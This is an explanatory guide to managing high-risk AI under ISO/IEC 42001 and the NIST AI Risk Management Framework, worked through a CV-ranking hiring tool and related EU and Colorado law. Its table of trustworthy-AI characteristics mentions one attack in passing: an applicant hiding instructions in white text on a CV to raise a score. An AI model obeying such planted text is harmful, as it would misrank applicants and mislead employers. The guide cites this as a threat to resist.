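# Risk management for high-risk AI under ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

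## What are these two standards, and which AI systems count as high-risk?

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, both from 2023, describe how organisations should manage the risks of artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The NIST framework is free guidance from the US government and has no certificate. Both cover AI of every kind, including systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Lawmakers have set stricter rules for many of those systems, often calling them "high-risk".

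### Who wrote them, and why

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. According to the framework, AI needs separate treatment from ordinary software because the data behind a system can change over time, sometimes without warning, and failures are hard to spot in complicated settings. The results also depend on who operates the system and where. NIST is now revising the framework.

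ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023. It was prepared by a joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), worldwide bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The standard (*Information technology*, 2023) is for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. The drafters' reasons overlap with NIST's. They mention automated decisions that nobody can see into or explain, systems built from data instead of rules written by programmers, and systems that keep learning in use and so change their behaviour. They gave the standard the same clause structure as ISO's other management standards, such as the one for information security, so that a company can add AI to a management system it already runs.

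The two standards share much, but not all, of their vocabulary because each draws on the other organization's work. NIST adapted its definition of risk from an older ISO standard, and a note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to the NIST framework for the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle.

### A law, a standard and a framework

Unlike a law, ISO/IEC 42001 binds an organisation only once the organisation adopts it or promises a customer that it will. After that, the organisation can fail to conform. The standard uses the word "shall" for its requirements and defines conformity as fulfilling a requirement. For example, top management must establish an AI policy that includes a commitment to continual improvement. An auditor can ask for the policy and record a nonconformity if the commitment is missing.

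The NIST framework gives an auditor much less to check against. NIST intended organisations to apply it "in varying degrees and capacities". One company might work through every suggested outcome and keep records of each, while another holds a workshop and borrows some of the terms. Both can say they follow NIST, and neither has broken a rule. "Conforming to NIST" is therefore a looser claim than conforming to ISO/IEC 42001, and its meaning depends on what the company did.

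Many companies prefer this arrangement. Schlenoff's slides, *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (2026), reproduce comments that firms sent to the White House in 2025. Schneider Electric argued that developers and deployers who assess their own risks have the flexibility to manage each use appropriately. That seems right, since a hospital and a games studio have little reason to take the same measures, but it also means that an outsider learns almost nothing from a company's claim alone.

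The ISO standard is firmer, but it is mostly about process. A certificate covers an organisation's management system, not any particular AI product. The organisation decides what that system includes and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, Davies says the standard gives little detail and warns that it cannot replace compliance with local law. He also advises organisations to check that their certifier is registered with the national accreditation body.

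### The hiring tool and the language of risk

A hiring tool can illustrate all of this. A software company builds a tool that scores job applicants by comparing their applications with the job description, and sells it to employers. A recruiter with 500 applications for one post sees a ranked list, reads perhaps the top 30, and decides whom to interview. The recruiter can ignore the ranking. The applicants neither buy nor use the tool.

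This is a fairly easy case for both documents, because the tool makes predictions and a person acts on them. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI standards division, calls governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" when organisations apply them to agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

The basic terms, applied to the tool:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How likely an event is, combined with how serious its consequences would be | The tool may score people with career breaks too low, and they may lose work as a result |
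| Harm | A negative effect on people, organisations, society or the environment | A qualified nurse who spent two years caring for a parent gets no interview |
| Control | A measure that changes a risk or keeps it where it is | A recruiter reads a random sample of low-ranked applications before rejecting anyone |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after controls are in place | The sample misses some qualified people |
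| Risk tolerance | The amount of residual risk an organisation is prepared to accept in pursuing its aims | The software company will release the tool if scoring errors cost no more than 2 in 100 qualified applicants their place on the shortlist |
| Provider | The organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name | The software company |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses an AI system in its own work | The employer |

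A less likely fault can be the greater risk if its consequences are more serious. Suppose one fault garbles the CV of 1 applicant in 50, and a recruiter repairs each one the next day. Another fault causes 1 applicant in 1,000 to miss out on an interview. The first is twenty times as likely, but most people would call the second the greater risk.

The three main texts also define risk differently. NIST combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines risk as only the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is any departure from what the organisation expected. Unexpectedly strong sales of the hiring tool would count as a risk under this definition. The drafters recognised that it was broad and left each organisation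 to adopt a view of risk that fits its sector.

ISO/IEC note that controls may not have the effect people intended or assumed. For example, human review may catch few errors if a recruiter has ten minutes to read forty low-ranked applications. Neither document sets a level of risk tolerance. NIST says this explicitly, although it expects organisations to follow any limits that law or their sector already imposes. Two providers could find the same error rate in the same kind of tool, and one could release it while the other held it back, with both following the framework.

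The EU Act, Colorado's law and ISO/IEC 42001 use different names for the parties. Under the EU Act's definitions, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, an employer that commissions its own ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. Colorado's law calls the provider a "developer", a term that excludes a company that builds a tool purely for internal use. ISO/IEC 42001 lists "AI deployers" among AI producers, along with developers and testers, and puts customers and users in a separate group. Here, "deployer" always means the organisation that uses the tool, as in the EU Act.

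### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

Suppose the tool marks down applicants over 55. Those applicants lose a chance of work. The provider risks a lawsuit, a lost customer or bad publicity, but only to the extent that somebody finds out. Rejected applicants seldom learn why an employer rejected them, so the provider's risk can stay small while the applicants' risk is large. Other risks, such as a cheaper rival product, threaten the provider but harm no applicant.

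ISO/IEC 42001 covers both kinds of risk, in different clauses. In the AI risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), an organisation first identifies the risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, then works out what those risks would mean for the organisation, individuals and societies. A harm to applicants that affects none of the provider's objectives could therefore be missed at the first step, before anyone has assessed its severity. This is less likely if fair treatment of applicants is one of those objectives. Clause 6.1.4 adds a safeguard by requiring a separate AI system impact assessment, which starts from the effects on people and covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

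Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation's designated management approves the residual risk, which is the risk left after treatment. But according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". In the hiring case, managers at the software company accept a risk that falls mainly on job applicants, who have no part in the decision. NIST suggests documenting residual risks, which should make the provider think them through and inform end users about them. This does less to help applicants, because the end user is the recruiter. NIST also notes that the people who may be harmed are not always the direct users.

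The provider and the deployer also see different risks. A provider often does not know how customers will use its system, and a deployer may not realise that its own use creates risks the provider never considered. For example, an employer might rank warehouse workers with a tool that the provider tested on office jobs. The provider's risk assessment could be careful and honest and still not cover those workers.

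### Where the label "high-risk" comes from

Neither document contains a legal list of high-risk systems. Under both, the organisation ranks its own risks and gives the worst ones the most attention. NIST suggests a higher starting priority for systems trained on large amounts of sensitive or personal data, and for systems whose outputs affect people directly or indirectly. It also says that where severe harm is happening or imminent, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. Legislators define the formal label "high-risk" by the danger to people (sometimes also to property), not to the provider's business.

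*Article 6* of the EU AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. In the first, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

In July 2026 the EU tightened this route. The old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked covering too much, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new wording, which is also in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. In an infusion pump,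 for instance, software that stops the flow when the dose runs too high would be a safety component, but software that predicts when the hospital should reorder tubing would not.

The second route to high-risk status is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses of AI. It includes biometrics, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The list also includes employment. That entry, quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption is for systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions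 without replacing human review, or only prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

Colorado's 2024 act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, but the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law on automated tools in "consequential decisions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines these as decisions that affect a person's access to, selection for or pay in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Some decisions about prices and terms also count. The law covers a tool if it "materially influences" such a decision, which means that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

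The two laws cover many of the same systems but classify them by different tests. The EU classification depends heavily on the provider's intended use for the system, so a provider can usually settle it before the first sale. Colorado's test is mainly whether a tool shapes a decision about someone. Colorado also has no counterpart to the product-safety route, so the infusion pump software would not be covered merely for being a safety component. The results also differ for similar tools in some borderline cases. A platform that ranks self-employed plumbers for householders is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidance, but Colorado's employment category covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship.

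The hiring tool falls under both laws. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, include a worked example of nearly the same product, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and rankings for recruiters. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision and could, for example, push down or exclude women or disabled applicants. In Colorado, the result follows almost directly from the definitions, because employment is a covered area, job applicants count as consumers, and the legislature named ranking and scoring among the ways a tool can influence a decision.

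Much recruitment software is not high-risk. The Commission's draft excludes programs that schedule interviews or check professional licences against an official register. If the provider removed the hiring tool's scores and left only a database of CVs for recruiters to search by hand, the tool would probably fall outside both laws, though in the EU the provider would still have to document why it is not high-risk before putting it on the market.

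## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of an organisation?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up a management system for its AI, run it, check it and correct its faults. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that wants a certificate must meet all of them. The organisation has some choice over the controls listed in Annex A. India has adopted the standard without changes, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the same requirements. CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC's text unmodified in March 2026.

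Most clauses require the organisation to keep a record, which the standard calls "documented information". Records can be in any format, and the amount can vary with the organisation's size and the complexity of its work, so a ten-person firm could keep everything in one shared folder.

### Context and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

Under clause 4, an organisation works out which internal and external issues affect its AI, such as laws, contracts and competitors. It also has to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. It then determines its role for each AI system and identifies its "interested parties", meaning anyone who can affect its decisions, can be affected by them or believes they are affected. Job applicants, for example, are interested parties of the company that makes the hiring tool. The company has to work out what they need, but it also decides which of those needs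 its management system will address. It could note that applicants want an explanation of a low score and decide that its management system will not address this.

The main record required by clause 4 is a written scope, which sets the boundaries of the management system. The scope can cover only part of an organisation. In that case, under the standard's definitions, "organization" means only that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. A large software company could include its hiring products and leave out its credit-scoring products, so a customer who sees the company's certificate should read the scope first.

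Clause 5 requires top management to provide resources, build the AI management system's requirements into ordinary business processes and adopt an AI policy. The policy, which is the only document the clause expressly requires, must suit the organisation's purpose, give a basis for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also make someone responsible for conformance and for reporting on how well the system performs.

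### Risk assessment and impact assessment (clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4)

Most of the risk requirements are in clause 6. Before assessing any risks, the organisation sets its risk criteria, the rules that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. NIST's crosswalk between the two documents pairs this step with the NIST framework's recommendation to document risk tolerance. For the hiring tool, one criterion could be the limit of 2 lost places per 100 qualified applicants.

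In the risk assessment, the organisation first identifies the risks that affect its AI objectives, then works out their consequences. It estimates a realistic likelihood for each risk where it can, and gives each risk a level. Finally, it compares these levels with its risk criteria and ranks the risks for treatment.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can choose how to determine the level of risk. It may, for example, multiply scores for likelihood and severity, or sort risks into high, medium and low. The process must be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results when the organisation repeats it. If two assessors looked at the same evidence and one called a fault minor while the other called it severe, the organisation would have trouble showing that its process met this requirement. The organisation must keep a record of the process and, under clause 8, of the results.

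The impact assessment starts from the effects on people, and the assessor must consider the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions whose laws apply. Annex B suggests asking whether the system affects people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being or human rights. It also calls for attention to the needs of groups such as children, older people, people with impairments and workers. The organisation must document the result but can decide whether to share it externally.

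Clause 6.1.4 connects the two assessments by requiring the organisation to consider the results of the impact assessment in the risk assessment. Suppose the impact assessment of the hiring tool finds that people returning from a career break could lose interviews at many employers at once, because all those employers use the same tool. The company records this finding as a possible consequence in the risk assessment, estimates its likelihood, perhaps from test results, and compares the resulting level of risk with the criteria. Without the impact assessment, the company might have considered one lost interview at a time and rated the risk much lower.

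"Consider" is a fairly weak word, though, because a company could read the finding, judge it unimportant and take no action. The standard's definition of an impact assessment is stronger, because it describes a process in which the organisation identifies, evaluates and *addresses* impacts. An auditor who found a serious impact with no follow-up could cite that definition. The company could answer that a definition is not a requirement, and the wording of clause 6.1.4 would partly support that argument.

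### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability (clause 6.1.3)

After ranking its risks, the organisation chooses how to treat them. It might reduce a risk, avoid it by dropping a feature, or accept it. It then determines all the controls it needs to carry out those choices, and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any that are necessary.

The order of these steps matters because a company that started from Annex A could adopt every control there and still have nothing that deals with career breaks. Starting from the risks makes this less likely. The team can then use the comparison with Annex A to find general measures, such as a channel for reporting concerns, that it may have forgotten while focused on one fault. If Annex A does not cover a risk, the organisation must identify additional controls, which it can design itself or take from another source.

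The organisation writes up these choices in a statement of applicability. The statement contains the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation may exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it, for example, or because no law or other outside requirement calls for it. According to a note to the definition, the statement must also reflect every risk the organisation has identified. Here is how part of one might look for an employer that uses the hiring tool:

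| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use of the AI system (A.9.4) | Included | Recruiters might use the tool for jobs on which the provider never tested it |
| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Included | The employer relies on the software company for updates |
| Processes for responsible design and development (A.6.1.3) | Excluded | The employer buys the tool and develops no AI |
| Recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications | Added by the employer | The ranking may hide qualified people, and no control in Annex A deals with this directly |

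The organisation also writes a risk treatment plan, which must be approved by the managers who accept the residual risk. It has to tell its staff about the controls, but it shows them to interested parties only "as appropriate". Some companies choose to be open about them. SAP, for example, has a web page for its statement of applicability, which compares the company's controls with those in Annex A. But the standard does not give a rejected applicant the right to see the employer's statement.

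The rest of clause 6 requires the organisation to set written AI objectives, measurable "if practicable", and to decide who will pursue each one, with what resources and by when. The organisation must also plan any changes to the management system.

### Support and operation (clauses 7 and 8)

Clause 7 covers the resources, skills and documents that the management system needs. The organisation decides what competence its staff must have, makes sure they have it, and keeps evidence such as training records. Staff must know the AI policy and what happens if the organisation fails to conform. The organisation must also protect its documents, track their versions and decide how long to keep them. These controls matter after a complaint. If an applicant challenges a score from last March, the provider needs to find the risk assessment for the version of the AI system that was running then.

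Under clause 8, the organisation puts its plans into practice. It implements the controls that it chose in clause 6, monitors whether they work, and considers corrective action if they do not. It must also control any outside products and services that matter to the management system. The three risk processes then repeat:

- **Risk assessment (8.2).** The organisation repeats it at planned intervals, or when significant changes are proposed or occur.
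- **Risk treatment (8.3).** The organisation carries out the treatment plan and verifies that it works. A new risk that needs treatment goes back through the process in clause 6.1.3, and so does an old one whose treatment has failed.
- **Impact assessment (8.4).** The organisation repeats it at planned intervals, or when someone proposes a significant change.

The organisation must keep the results of every risk assessment, which lets an auditor compare them over time. If a risk has had the same rating for three years while complaints about it have doubled, the records should show the mismatch.

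A significant change that nobody proposed still triggers a new risk assessment, but clause 8.4, which covers impact assessments, mentions only proposed changes. Suppose a factory closes and the hiring tool suddenly receives thousands of applications from people in their fifties. Read literally, clause 8 requires a new risk assessment but lets the impact assessment wait until its next planned date. The drafters may not have intended this difference, and a careful provider would do both assessments.

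### Evaluation and improvement (clauses 9 and 10)

Clause 9 requires three kinds of checking. First, the organisation monitors and measures its own performance. Davies points out that it can decide what to measure. Second, it carries out internal audits at planned intervals to see whether the management system meets both the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether people follow it. The auditors must be impartial, and a small company can hire an outsider. (Certifiers carry out separate audits under ISO/IEC 42006.) Third, top management reviews the whole system. The review must cover trends in audit results, measurements and past failures, and any changes in what interested parties need. The organisation must record the results of each kind of check.

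Clause 10 deals with nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, whether or not they cause harm. If the company skips a planned review, that is a nonconformity even if nobody suffers. If the tool denies a qualified nurse an interview but the overall error rate stays within the company's limit, there may be no nonconformity.

When an organisation finds a nonconformity, it must correct it, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Suppose the software company released an update without repeating its risk assessment. Doing the assessment late would correct the failure, but the company would also have to ask why it happened. It might find that its release checklist didn't include the assessment. It would then add that step, check its other products for the same gap, and later review whether the change had worked. The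 company would record the failure, the action it took and the result.

### The 38 controls of Annex A

Annex A has nine groups of controls. Each group has one objective, except the one on the AI system life cycle, which has two, so there are ten objectives.

| Group | Objective, in brief | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | Management gives direction and support | 3 |
| A.3 Internal organisation | People inside the organisation are accountable | 2 |
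| A.4 Resources | The organisation knows what data, tools, computing and people each system relies on | 5 |
| A.5 Impact assessment | The organisation assesses effects on people and societies throughout the life cycle | 4 |
| A.6.1 Guidance for development | The organisation has aims and processes for responsible design | 2 |
| A.6.2 Life cycle | Each stage has criteria and requirements | 7 |
| A.7 Data | The organisation understands the role and effects of data | 5 |
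| A.8 Information for interested parties | Interested parties can understand and assess the risks | 4 |
| A.9 Use | The organisation uses AI responsibly and follows its own policies | 3 |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | The parties divide responsibilities and risks properly | 3 |

Annex A contains 38 controls, but secondary sources often get the total wrong. GSDC's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer* gives 37, while Bastion, a compliance company, gives 39 controls in ten areas but names only nine areas. The numbering may partly explain these errors, because the controls in most groups start at 2 (A.2.2, A.2.3 and so on). A supplier's statement of applicability should have 38 entries from Annex A, plus any controls the supplier has added.

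Most of the controls are a sentence long. Three of them show how much, and how little, a sentence can require.

**Data quality (A.7.4).** The organisation must write down its requirements for data quality and make sure that the data it uses to develop and operate the system meet them. The hiring company might require that its training data contain no duplicates and at least 500 CVs with a career break of over a year. *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024), by the audit firm Schellman, suggests further questions, such as how bias would affect performance and fairness, and whether anyone has contaminated the training data. But the standard defines data quality as meeting the organisation's *own* requirements for a given context. A company that never thought about career breaks could train its tool on CVs that had none and still satisfy this control, so the risk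 assessment would have to catch the omission.

**Event logs (A.6.2.8).** The organisation must decide at which stages of the life cycle the system should keep logs, and must keep them at least while the system is in use. The control does not list what a log should contain. A log with only the date and the score would show that an applicant ranked 212th out of 500, but not which version of the model produced the score or what the model took from the CV, so nobody could work out what went wrong. A separate ISO/IEC standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging.

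**Suppliers (A.10.3).** The organisation must have a process to ensure that its use of suppliers' products and services fits its own approach to responsible AI. If the hiring company uses another firm's language model to read CVs, it might ask that firm for test results, require notice of updates and rerun its own tests after each update. The duty is on the buyer, so the model's supplier need not follow ISO/IEC 42001. Control A.10.2 requires the organisation to ensure that responsibilities are divided among suppliers, partners and customers. Otherwise, when a fault appears, each company may assume that another is dealing with it.

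### Annexes B, C and D

Annexes A and B are normative, meaning that they form part of the standard's requirements. Annexes C and D are informative and only give background. Although Annex A is normative, an organisation does not have to adopt every control in it. The organisation must compare its own controls with those in the annex, consider the relevant ones and explain any it leaves out.

Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control and takes up about half of the standard's 51 pages. The organisation must consider this guidance but can change or replace it without justifying this in the statement of applicability. The guidance is often much more demanding than the control. For instance, control A.3.3 requires only a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system. According to Annex B, the process should offer confidentiality or anonymity, have qualified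 staff with powers to investigate, protect people from reprisals and produce a response within a suitable time.

Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk for an organisation to consider. The eleven objectives include fairness, safety, privacy, robustness and environmental impact, and the seven sources of risk include the level of automation and the complexity of the setting. If the hiring company adopts fairness as an objective, it has to look for unfair scoring in its risk assessment. Annex D covers the use of the standard in different sectors and alongside other management systems.

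### Two guides to the method

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for assessing risk but mostly leaves the choice of method to the organisation. Its introduction states that the standard avoids "specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can combine other standards with their own experience. Two other ISO/IEC documents provide much of the missing detail. Both are guidance, so an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following either.

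ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, covers AI risk management. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and follows the same structure. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that an organisation start with an inventory of where it develops or uses AI, so that it doesn't overlook any systems when assessing risk. The governing body sets the overall risk appetite, and managers identify, assess and treat individual risks. Much of the detailed work belongs in individual projects, and lessons from them should reach the people in charge of strategy.

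The guide also gives outsiders a larger role. People affected by an automated decision can give their views on where a human should check the result, and can help define fairness and identify bias. For the hiring tool, that could mean asking people who have returned from career breaks what a fair score would take into account. The guide suggests comparing the AI system with whatever it replaces. Recruiters who read 500 applications without a tool also miss good people, and an assessment that leaves this out may exaggerate the added risk. On several topics, including how to evaluate the risk framework, the guide only refers readers to ISO 31000, so a company will probably need both.

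ISO/IEC 42005 does a similar job for the impact assessment. ISO/IEC completed the final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment*, in January 2025 and published the standard that May, with a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template. The draft lists many reasons to consider a new assessment, such as changes in the system's users, data, performance or surroundings. The sudden wave of older applicants would be one of these changes, although clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not clearly cover it. If the organisation plans a change itself, it should finish the new assessment before making the change.

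The draft also defines foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". This would include a tired recruiter who treats the ranking as a decision and never looks below number 30. Hackers are not intended users, so the company would have to deal with them as a security risk instead.

An organisation can use a short impact assessment to sort its systems and do a full one only for those it considers "high-risk". It must then document how it defines the term, and its definition need not match the legal one. The hiring company could decide that only medical products are high-risk. Its tool would then get only the short assessment, even though EU law treats it as high-risk.

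### Is the standard empty?

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limits, and neither guide supplies them. The organisation chooses its own error limits, measure of fairness and acceptable level of risk. It also decides how often to repeat its assessments, how good its data must be and which managers approve the residual risk. Applicable outside requirements narrow these choices, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet them.

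Critics might reasonably call this empty. One provider of a hiring tool could allow 2 lost places per 100 qualified applicants and another could allow 20, yet both could hold certificates. Davies is milder. He thinks the lack of prescription will suit organisations that are already developing their own frameworks, but not those that want a complete template.

The usual reply is that no single threshold suits every use. An error rate of 2 in 100 might be tolerable in a tool that suggests songs, debatable in one that ranks job applicants and disastrous in one that controls an infusion pump. A threshold for fairness is even harder to set, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job, and 30 of the younger and 50 of the older have the required experience. A tool that makes no mistakes will shortlist 30 and 50. This is fair if fairness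 means equal error rates, but unfair if it means shortlisting the same share of each group. To shortlist 40 from each, the employer would have to include 10 younger people without the experience and turn away 10 older people who have it. A standard for every industry cannot sensibly prescribe one measure of fairness for everyone.

This reply explains why there is no universal number, but it does not justify leaving the choice entirely to the organisation. ISO/IEC could have required providers to publish their limits, or to defend them to the people who bear the risk. ISO/IEC could also have set different limits for different uses.

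The requirements still impose some discipline. A company that conforms has to write down its criteria, assess its systems against them, keep the results and get a manager to accept the remaining risk. If the first provider set a limit of 2 errors in 100 and then measured 5, it could reduce the errors, accept the excess or loosen the limit. Each choice would leave a record, and the last two would be awkward to explain later. A company with no management system could avoid measuring errors at all. But the discipline depends on the limit the company chose at the start, and the provider that allowed 20 in 100 would easily pass the same test.

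## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask for?

The NIST framework describes the qualities an AI system should have and the results an organisation should achieve in managing the system's risks. The first of its two parts explains how to think about risk and sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The second, called the Core, contains four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence long.

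The sentences in the framework's Core describe outcomes instead of giving orders. For instance, Map 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST states that the Core is not a checklist, so a company can compare its own practice with that sentence and decide whether to close any gap.

### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The NIST framework has more to offer than ISO/IEC 42001 on what the AI system itself should be like. Here are the characteristics from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), applied to the hiring tool:

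| Characteristic | Meaning, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it keeps doing it under the expected conditions | High scores go to people who can do the work, in March as well as in January |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | This is usually a minor issue, but a bad ranking of lorry drivers could put people in danger |
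| Secure and resilient | The system resists attacks and copes with unexpected events | An applicant cannot raise a score by hiding instructions in white text on a CV |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results | An applicant can learn that a tool ranked the application, and whom to contact |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system produced an output and what the output means | A recruiter can see that a low score comes mainly from a missing licence |
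| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information | The tool does not infer from a CV that an applicant is pregnant |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Equally qualified men and women get similar scores |

NIST treats being valid and reliable, the first characteristic, as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. A tool that assigned scores at random would treat every group alike and reveal no private information, but no employer should use it because its scores would not be valid.

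The last characteristic, fairness with harmful bias managed, covers more than prejudice. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without it. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, as when an employer's old promotion records favour men and the tool learns from them. Statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, such as training data with very few nurses who qualified abroad. Human-cognitive bias affects how people use the output, as when a recruiter trusts a score of 62 more than the CV it came from. Reducing these biases does not guarantee fairness, because the scores could be balanced while a blind applicant still cannot use the application form.

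An organisation cannot maximise all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI at once, because improving one can make another worse. NIST notes that interpretability can conflict with accuracy and with privacy. It also warns that when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness.

As an example of this last conflict, suppose 10,000 people apply through the hiring tool and 40 of them declare a disability. The tool shortlists 12 of the 40, or 30%, compared with 40% of everyone else. To protect the privacy of the 40, the company adds a random error of up to 4 to each count before its analysts see it. The analysts might now see anything from 8 to 16 shortlisted, or 20% to 40%, so they can't use the counts to test for fairness because they can't tell a large gap from no gap. The same error changes the rate for the other 9,960 applicants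 by at most about 0.04 percentage points.

Analysis can show that such a conflict exists and how large it is, but according to NIST it cannot settle what to do. That depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should decide openly and be able to justify the result. Trade-offs have a limit, though, because NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. It gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable one, so a company that gave up fairness altogether for better security would be misusing the idea of a trade-off.

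### Govern

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to one AI system at a time. Govern's six categories cover policies, accountability, workforce diversity and human oversight, a culture of attention to risk, engagement with people outside the organisation, and third-party software and data.

Some of the subcategories are quite practical. Govern 1.6 calls for "mechanisms" to inventory AI systems, since nobody can manage the risks of a forgotten pilot project that is still scoring applicants. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case high-risk data or AI systems from another company fail. If the hiring tool relies on an outside language model to read CVs, the provider needs a plan for the day the model goes offline. (The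 organisation decides what counts as "high-risk" here.)

Other subcategories are much harder to check. Under Govern 4.1, an organization should have policies that foster a "safety-first mindset". An outsider can read the policies but will struggle to find out what engineers do when a deadline is close.

### Map

NIST expects most users to move from Govern to Map, though they can perform the functions in any order and should return to them repeatedly. In Map, an organisation works out what the system is for and whom it could affect. Map's five categories cover the context, the type of system, its expected benefits and costs, the risks of its components, and its impacts on people.

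Under Map 1.1, the organisation should understand and document the system's intended purposes, its users, the relevant laws and the settings where people will use it. Under Map 2.2, it should also document the system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output. The hiring tool's provider could list as a limit that it has never tested the tool on applications for senior posts. Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad, based on evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team.

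At the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first "go/no-go decision", which includes asking whether it needs AI at all. An employer that gets 15 applications per post, for example, may not need AI to screen them, because a recruiter can read them all in an afternoon.

### Measure

Measure is the largest function, with 22 subcategories. Its four categories cover choosing methods, evaluating the system, tracking risks over time, and gathering feedback on whether the measurements work. The second category has 13 of the subcategories, which together cover all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

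Under Measure 1.1, organisations measure the most significant risks first and document any that they will not or cannot measure. Otherwise, someone reading the test report could mistake an unmeasured risk for a low one. Under Measure 1.3, they involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Under Measure 2.3, they test the system in conditions similar to those of actual use, so a provider that had tested the hiring tool only on tidy sample CVs would need to do more testing.

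The framework sets a stricter test for safety than for bias, which matters for the hiring tool. Measure 2.6 requires a demonstration that "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", while Measure 2.11 requires only that the organisation evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A company could find a large gap between the scores of men and women, document it and satisfy Measure 2.11 without reducing the gap. Acting on the finding falls under the next function.

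### Manage

In Manage, the organisation acts on what it has found. The categories cover prioritising and responding to risks, planning to increase benefits and reduce harm, handling third parties, and monitoring and communicating after release.

Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment "should proceed". If it does, the organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. Under Manage 2.1, the organisation also considers "viable non-AI alternative systems", which are worth reconsidering once test results are available. Manage 2.4 calls for the means, and a responsible person, to override or switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

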